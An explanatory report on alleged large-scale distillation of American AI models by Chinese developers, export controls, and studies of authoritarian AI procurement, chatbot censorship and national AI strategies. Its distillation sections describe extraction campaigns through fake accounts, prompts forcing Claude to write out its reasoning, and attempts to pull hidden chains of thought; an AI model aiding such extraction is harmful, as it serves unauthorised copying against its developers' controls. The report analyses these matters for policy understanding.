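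Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These are good reasons to suspect the companies, but they depend largely on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the disclosure to defend the tighter chip controls it has long supported.

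In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

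In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fake accounts, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology but also backed open-weight models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

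### The September advisory and what followed

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

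SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek had used a long list of American models, including GPT-5, in a campaign that contributed to R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions. The list is therefore poor evidence of how much the original R1, which shocked investors, depended on American models.

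The agencies also said DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the "true cost" of distilled data. Adding the purchase price of that data might not change the figure much. By Lambert's method, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February contain at most about 3.75 billion tokens, which would cost less than $200,000 even at Fable's price. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to create equally good data itself. SecureWorld points out that the agencies relied on DeepSeek's own technical report and did no independent accounting.

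Two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, all of which it or the government had already named except Xiaomi and SenseTime. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the new figures for four of the seven.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
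| Alibaba | 28.8 million | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | none | over 3.4 million | June and July |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase could reflect better detection, especially for Alibaba, whose two counts cover overlapping periods.

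The exchanges also differ in purpose. Operators linked to Alibaba allegedly attached the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, according to Exame. Forwarding gives customers a better answer immediately and may also produce training data, so the exchange counts don't measure how much material the companies trained on.

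OpenAI later said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

### How China and the companies respond

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

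Chinese officials sounded less absolute in private than in public. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft. They made no firm commitments. This account comes from an unnamed American official.

Distillation is a standard technique. Frontier companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells customers a tool for making custom models this way. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unauthorised copying and opposed sweeping restrictions. They also have commercial interests at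 stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone allowed to buy them, Meta releases open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts those made by others.

American AI companies also face a charge of hypocrisy, because authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on their work without permission. A company that trained on other people's writing is in a weak position to complain when somebody trains on its model's output. But the strongest part of the American case is that the distillers got access through false accounts and resellers, which someone can object to even if they think the training itself is fair.

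### How much distillation explains

The three agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. An American official went further and told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three people were anonymous and could have been defending their own side.

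Lambert's figure is the most useful independent estimate, but it only measures volume. CNAS compares it with an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of post-training. CNAS says the extracted tokens would exceed this dataset by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies, but an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as the dataset. The companies also took unequal amounts. At the 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert's range implies, MiniMax got about 20 to 50 times as many tokens as R1's dataset contained, while DeepSeek got 1.4 billion to 3.75 billion, fewer than the dataset contained.

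The volume of distilled answers is also a poor measure of how much a developer benefits, because it may throw most of them away or get a lot from a few excellent ones, as East Germany did with stolen documents. To measure the benefit directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says nobody outside the company has the model, the other training data or the full set of distilled answers, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI did a more limited study of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation clearly improved their results on specific tests.

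The models' strengths don't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. Developers could have produced this pattern by copying the skills that are easiest to extract, or by concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS also argues that the companies are technically skilled and compete in a fiercely competitive market, so running such elaborate campaigns for nothing would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that distillation helps, but a much weaker one that it helps a lot, because a company would spend a few million dollars on a model's answers even for a modest improvement.

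Warnings from Chinese researchers suggest that experts there take distillation seriously. CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation probably made a real difference to post-training, but the public evidence falls well short of showing that it is the main reason for Chinese progress. A developer still had to pre-train a good model before that model could learn much from Claude's answers.

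### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters published findings from its review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources are valuable because most were not written in response to an accusation.

Researchers described the practice openly. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba staff described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model to organise such work.

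Distillation has also spread into industry, where companies have developed software to automate it and specialised workers prepare the training material. This makes it hard to dismiss every American accusation as slander, although a published paper about a few thousand answers is very different from a secret operation with thousands of false accounts.

The Chinese government encourages distillation, but Reuters found no document in which officials told companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial uses. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged methods that need less computing power. Officials apparently want small models that factories can afford, and a company could make these by distilling its own larger model or another Chinese one.

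A secret government order to copy Claude wouldn't appear in a public policy document, so its absence there doesn't prove that no order exists. But the American agencies didn't claim to have found one. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. If that is true, the companies were unsure what their government would tolerate.

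Some Chinese researchers have military goals for distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Some of the researchers had ties to the army or the defence industry, and some developed ways to hide evidence of copying. Some of the distilled models were meant for surveillance, public security or cyber operations. These findings don't establish why companies such as Moonshot or MiniMax use distillation.

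Anthropic's account of DeepSeek contains the best evidence of an ideological use. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics. If so, an American model helped with Chinese censorship. But DeepSeek's reason could have been purely commercial, because a company can't sell a chatbot in China that ignores the censorship rules.

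### Blocking the answers

American companies have tried to stop distillation by looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, checking customers' identities more carefully, sharing warning signs with one another, and hiding their models' chains of thought. The September advisory also recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and might never find out.

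If distillation matters as much as the American agencies believe, effective defences should noticeably slow the companies that depend on it. There are some early signs that the defences work. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills because the model was too well protected. Z.AI then turned to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, a summary of a Reuters report, says Moonshot switched to distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

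Both companies found a substitute, so a developer that protects its own model may mostly push distillers towards another developer's, though the substitutes could be worse. Meta's open-weight models pose a further problem, because no American company can monitor what someone asks a downloaded copy.

### The November rule on overseas computing

American export controls have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. Operators of overseas data centres now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Head Topics. Some operators that already provided such services have until 17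 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will consider each request individually.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported actual and possible release delays at two Chinese developers. The story, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

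Only Z.AI's delay had already happened. The rule can't have contributed much to it, because the rule was a week old and existing operators still had time to apply for licences, unless operators cut off their Chinese customers in advance. Moonshot's delay was a forecast of what would happen if it lost access completely, which might never occur.

Z.AI's delay could also have an ordinary cause, since large models often run late. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters (individual weights), roughly four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that same week. A company also has reason to blame foreign restrictions for a delay, because that explanation sounds better to investors than an engineering mistake.

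### Why the two effects are hard to separate

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation should take effect sooner than limiting remote computing, because it interferes with the post-training of intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing should mostly affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need. Z.AI's releases don't fit this neatly, since its intermediate model came out while its flagship was late. But flagships need post-training too, and one company's releases are too few to test the idea.

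The two measures also strengthen each other. As an invented example, suppose a new model needs 100 units of compute for its main training, and a developer that can't buy answers needs another 20 to produce equally good training data itself. The table shows how long the work takes.

| | 10 units of compute a month | 5 units of compute a month |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can buy answers | 10 months | 20 months |
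| Developer can't buy answers | 12 months | 24 months |

Blocking distillation alone adds 2 months, and halving the compute alone adds 10. Both together add 14 months, 2 more than the sum of the two, because a developer with less compute also takes longer to make its own data. Someone who observes only a developer facing both measures can't tell how much delay each would have caused alone.

Comparing companies in 2027 may help show whether limited access to overseas computing or blocked distillation is slowing them more. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If overseas computing is the bigger constraint, Moonshot should slow down more than DeepSeek. If DeepSeek slows just as much, blocked distillation becomes a more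 likely explanation, although problems with Huawei's chips could have the same effect. Alibaba's results will be less informative because it depends on overseas computing and allegedly distils more than any other company.

Uren reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, returned to Nvidia's, and released the model much later than planned. DeepSeek allegedly had plenty of answers from American models to train on, so a lack of suitable chips can delay a model even when distillation is available.

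### Whether export controls prevent copying or encourage it

Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason to keep chip controls. A developer needs advanced chips to train on millions of answers, so restricting chips limits both copying and independent research. It says people who take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of that progress came from American models. Uren thinks chip controls would do more than anything in the April memo, and criticised the administration for loosening them.

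The opposite view is that the controls make developers want to copy. A Chinese company that could buy all the chips it wanted could generate more of its own training data. The former Alibaba engineer's account of getting more out of one expensive query supports this view. So does the way Chinese companies have responded to other restrictions. Just Security describes them stockpiling, smuggling, setting up front companies and renting chips abroad, and distillation looks like another such workaround.

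An August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, takes this criticism further, arguing that restrictions push Chinese firms to innovate and develop their own chips. Z.AI released GLM-4.5, a very competitive model, about six months after Washington put the company on its trade blacklist. Anthropic would reply that some of the innovation was copying, but its published figures for Z.AI come from the summer of 2026 and can't explain a model released a year earlier.

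Either argument can be right, depending on how severe the compute shortage is. Suppose a developer needs 50 batches of training examples to keep up with its rivals. Making a batch takes one unit of compute, and training on it takes another. With 100 units, the developer can do everything itself. With 60 units, it can make and use only 30 batches, but it could train on all 50 if it bought them, so it has a strong reason to copy. With 40 units, it can train on only 40 batches, even if it buys them all. In this example, moderate controls make copying more attractive, and only severe ones prevent the developer from keeping up by copying.

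Chinese developers were probably in the middle position before November 2026. They had too few chips to match American spending on research but enough to train good models on answers from American models. The new rule may move some of them towards the third position, if officials enforce it and the companies can't find enough chips elsewhere. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe.

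The controls probably explain some of the scale and persistence of Chinese distillation, but it would almost certainly exist without them. The developer with 100 units would still save 50 by buying its examples, a saving that would appeal to any company. OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models applies to American customers too, which suggests it expected firms outside China to try as well.

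Rivalry between the United States and China directly affects whether Chinese companies build their own models or copy American ones. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears what Beijing might do with the chips. The restrictions give Chinese companies another reason to copy, whatever they want AI for, and a reason to help Huawei replace Nvidia. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks switching to domestic chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

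## Studies of how authoritarian governments buy, use and censor AI

Researchers have collected purchase records, export deals and chatbot answers to study what authoritarian governments do with AI. Most of the data come from China. The best evidence on government purchases covers facial recognition contracts from 2013 to 2019, before today's language models existed.

### Local unrest and police purchases

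In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest. They matched almost 3 million government contracts with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people. They drew 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, including threats and political demands as well as protests.

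In simplified form, they estimated that

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + place effects + time effects + other influences.

The place effects account for lasting differences between prefectures (city-level districts), such as a rich city always buying more than a poor one. The time effects account for national changes, such as falling prices. With unrest and purchases both measured in standard deviations, β is about 0.2, so a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to about 0.7 more security contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture.

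Another factor could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, might anger evicted residents and give the local government more money to spend. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it is unrelated to a building boom. They used an algorithm to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, then looked only at the unrest that these combinations explained. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

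Weather predicted purchases only in combination with unrest elsewhere, so it seems unlikely that storms affected purchases directly, for instance by damaging equipment. Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Police departments that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new ones desk jobs, so they apparently bought the technology to use it rather than for show.

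### Whether facial recognition reduced later unrest

Beraja and colleagues asked if weather that favours unrest had less effect in places where the police already had more AI. Comparing unrest in places with and without facial recognition wouldn't have worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same increase raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. Combining AI with cameras reduced the effect by more than half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or competent local government.

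This finding is less certain than the one about purchases. Police AI, unlike the weather, isn't randomly distributed, and prefectures with more of it may also have had more informers or harsher police chiefs. Past unrest, police hiring and officials' career incentives didn't explain the result, but in two of the four versions of the analysis the effect of AI alone was only weakly significant. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

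### How police contracts helped the suppliers

The same study followed firms after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over two years, these firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms hadn't been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

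They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that got contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. That roughly tripled their chances, but so few of these firms export that the result depends on a small number of companies. Product counts are also a poor measure of quality, although the main results held when the researchers counted only new products and major upgrades.

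Part of the benefit seems to come from data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared police contracts that gave firms a lot of surveillance video with contracts that gave them little. Firms with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. A company can use police video to improve its face-matching software, then sell that software to a shopping centre.

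Surveillance may not be good for the economy overall. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in an earlier version of the paper that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and take resources from other work. *AI-tocracy* found no sign that facial-recognition firms without contracts lost out. But it didn't cover other fields, so it couldn't detect whether engineers had left medical AI, for example, to work for police suppliers.

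Security contracts increased firms' output of commercial software even when little unrest preceded them. The increase was at least as large, and possibly larger, after a lot of unrest. Suppliers therefore seem to benefit from police business and police data whether or not the government is reacting to protests.

### Who imports surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

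| Exporter | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies signed more deals for surveillance AI overall, but Beraja and colleagues find that autocracies and weak democracies import more of it relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies also rely more on China, which accounts for about 26% of their deals, compared with 9% for strong democracies.

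Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their imports didn't start rising before the unrest, and there was no similar link between unrest and imports for other advanced technology or for strong democracies. The purchases also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but a government that has decided to crack down might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, without one causing the other.

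These figures include only deals that companies announced, so they miss secret ones. American firms could have more reason than Chinese firms to hide sales to dictators, but leaving out American exports hardly changed the results, and at least one American company publicised a deal with Kuwait. The study is also better evidence of why governments buy than of why China sells. Chinese companies had a large home market for surveillance technology, became good at making it, and may simply have sold it to whoever wanted it.

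### The duty to uphold "core socialist values"

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that Article 4 of the rules bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. It also reports that companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

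The Chinese government leaves censorship to AI companies and checks their work, as it has long done with social media. The internet regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and can fine companies or shut them down. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 generative AI services, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

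### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and usually also in English. They repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, and the newest, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the results may not apply to the latest versions.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model also misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American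 models, so refusals are better evidence of censorship than errors are.

Training on censored text probably doesn't fully explain why Chinese models refused sensitive questions more often than American models. If it did, asking in English should have removed most of the difference. Asking in English reduced refusals, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that they weren't just worse or more cautious in general.

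ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the test released before the rules took effect. That fits the idea that the law caused the refusals, but one model is very little evidence. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less, and they don't claim to have proved that the law was the cause.

Refusals are much rarer when questions cover a wider range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek flagged only 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025, and that these were heavily concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. Someone who uses DeepSeek to write code may therefore never notice the censorship.

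Some of the blocking may happen outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. If a separate filter produces that message, someone who downloads the model and runs it privately would avoid the filter but still encounter whatever censorship the model learned in training.

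### Whether censorship makes a model less useful

There is very little evidence that political control makes models worse at ordinary tasks. Pan and Xu give one example, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A single refusal doesn't show that censorship reduces a model's general ability.

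A proper test would compare the same model with and without political training, on coding and medical questions as well as political ones. Until someone runs such a test, the commercial cost of censorship remains unclear. It could be small for a company that sells coding tools and large for one that sells a news service or a history tutor.

Pan and Xu think the harm to users depends on what they already know. Dissidents who ask about Liu Xiaobo may only be testing the model, while students could be trying to find out who he was and would be less likely to notice a false answer.

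### Russian models and the influence of state media

Russian chatbots also avoid politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex, both refused a very high share of questions in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The Russian refusals look like an effort to control what people in Russia can read, but the study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show who decided on the refusals or why.

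Models from countries that aren't authoritarian also refuse to discuss politicians. The consumer version of Google's Gemini refused unusually often because of its safety filters. The study also counted some answers as refusals when a model had only failed to identify the person. American companies may avoid the subject to prevent a public argument about bias, so it matters whether a model avoids all politicians or mainly those in power.

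A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. The difference seems to come partly from Chinese state-linked text in the training data. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries with varying levels of media control.

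Governments controlled their media long before chatbots existed, so most of this text probably wasn't written to influence AI. But according to the Nature study, governments now have more reason to control their media, because doing so could also change foreign models' answers.

### What the Chinese army buys

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of using civilian technology and institutions to modernise its army. According to CSET, which published the study, established defence companies lead, but newer suppliers and research institutions seem to play an important part. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* adds that state-owned conglomerates dominate by contract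 value, while newer companies win many of the smaller awards for software, data services and components.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 of these contracts in the two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The contracts included work on tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. The university's researchers also worked on distilling OpenAI's models. Some suppliers sell to both civilian and military customers. Defense One (2025) mentions technology that helps commercial ships find fish and could also help militia boats coordinate a blockade. It accuses China of tricking foreign consumers into paying for its military modernisation, but a company that sells to both fishermen and the navy may simply want more customers.

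Private companies were already important before the current generation of models. An earlier CSET report examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and found that most of the army's suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned defence enterprises. This is compatible with the later finding, since many small companies can share a minority of the money. The two studies counted different things, so the increase from nearly 350 contracts in one year to 2,857 notices in two doesn't show how fast military AI grew.

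Procurement records are also a poor guide to how the army uses commercial language models, because a unit can download DeepSeek or Qwen for free, without signing a contract that a researcher could find. The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual cases, such as the DeepSeek healthcare systems, and research papers that may never have led to a working product.

### Whether repression, commerce and military use feed one another

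The best-supported claim is that buying AI for repression helps the suppliers' commercial business. Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest, and the suppliers then produced more commercial software and became more likely to export. Those exports could strengthen authoritarian governments elsewhere, though it is harder to tell whether they did.

The cycle inside China may be slow. In the main estimate, a one-standard-deviation burst of unrest raises police purchases of AI in the next quarter by a fifth of a standard deviation. Police forces' accumulated AI almost certainly varies more between prefectures than one quarter's purchases do, so the extra purchases add less than a fifth of a standard deviation to the total. A full standard deviation of accumulated AI weakens the effect of favourable weather on unrest by a quarter, so one burst would weaken it by less than 5%. Police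 would need many rounds of buying before the technology made much difference to their control.

The military link is much less certain. Contract counts show that the army buys from companies and universities that also do civilian work. They don't show that army money improves these suppliers' commercial products, or that police suppliers make better weapons. Both are plausible, because drones and street cameras can use similar software to recognise objects. To find out, researchers could follow military suppliers before and after their first army contract, as Beraja and colleagues did with police suppliers.

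Democracies show part of the same pattern. *AI-tocracy* compares China with the United States, where the Pentagon's research agency DARPA helped create the internet, and with Israel, whose technology sector has military backing. Governments of any kind can therefore speed up innovation by buying what they want. The clearer difference is during unrest, when strong democracies didn't import more Chinese surveillance AI. But American or German police can buy from domestic companies, which import data would miss. A fair comparison would need to apply the test used on China to police purchases in a democracy.

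The effects of these purchases are also easier to show than officials' reasons for making them. Buying facial recognition straight after unrest looks like an attempt at political control, but a police chief might also want to protect shops from rioters, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe the motive directly. The state's motive for censoring chatbots is clearer because the rules spell out what models may not say, but the companies may censor only to stay in business. Pan and Xu measured the chatbots' answers but did not test whether those answers made anyone more loyal to the party.

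## What governments say they want from AI, and what they fund

Purchase records show what a police force or an army bought, but rarely why. Governments explain their aims at length in national strategies, though they may never fund what they promise. Comparing the strategies with budgets gives a better idea of which goals a government takes seriously.

### China's plans and funds

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The plan also promises AI for medicine, schools and care of the elderly, and calls for civilian and military researchers to share technology. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in the public mood early, and considered it irreplaceable for keeping society stable.

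The "AI Plus" initiative, which China's State Council set out in August 2025, is more about using AI than inventing it. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its main target is for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Progress will be hard to check, because a shop with a chatbot and a factory run by AI might both count as adopters.

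The manufacturing package of January 2026 sets more specific goals. By 2027, the eight agencies behind it want three to five general models in wide use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets. These goals are commercial, but the agencies also want a secure domestic supply of the key technology, which makes most sense for a country that expects foreigners to cut off its access.

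In their October 2025 recommendations for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, Communist Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies where China depends on foreign suppliers. They also wanted to build up unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces faster. Beijing is therefore open about wanting military AI, but it publishes very little about the programmes or their cost.

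China publishes no single AI budget. A national AI investment fund set up in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, while the latest national chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion. Local governments and state banks add more. Spending on chips is better evidence that Beijing wants independence from American suppliers than of what it wants to do with AI, because hospitals, censors, armies and online shops can all use chips.

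China presents itself abroad as generous with AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among developing countries and promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Such offers could help poorer countries and also give China influence over the rules.

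### America's plans and budgets

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and its first sentence describes a race for global dominance. Most of its more than 90 proposed actions serve commercial or military goals. These include faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and wider use of AI in the armed forces. The plan addresses welfare mainly through retraining for workers and AI for science. Under the plan, officials would also check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

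On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A government can reasonably refuse to pay for a biased chatbot, but the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and officials who decide what counts as neutral can favour their own views. China's censorship rules reach much further because they cover services offered to the public, while the American order covers only what agencies buy. The American order could still affect other users if companies prefer to train one model for everybody instead of a separate one for the government.

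The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. It also has a national security purpose, and some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The next month, the department announced about $320 million for it, around 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, although Genesis can use laboratories and computers that already exist.

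For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 42 times the Genesis announcement. Most of this was for drones and other vehicles, so the figure overstates spending on AI itself. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy with seven priority projects, including AI agents for managing battles and chatbots for about three million staff. *Инструмент не для всех*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites media reports that American forces have already used Anthropic's Claude, a general model, in planning and carrying out attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

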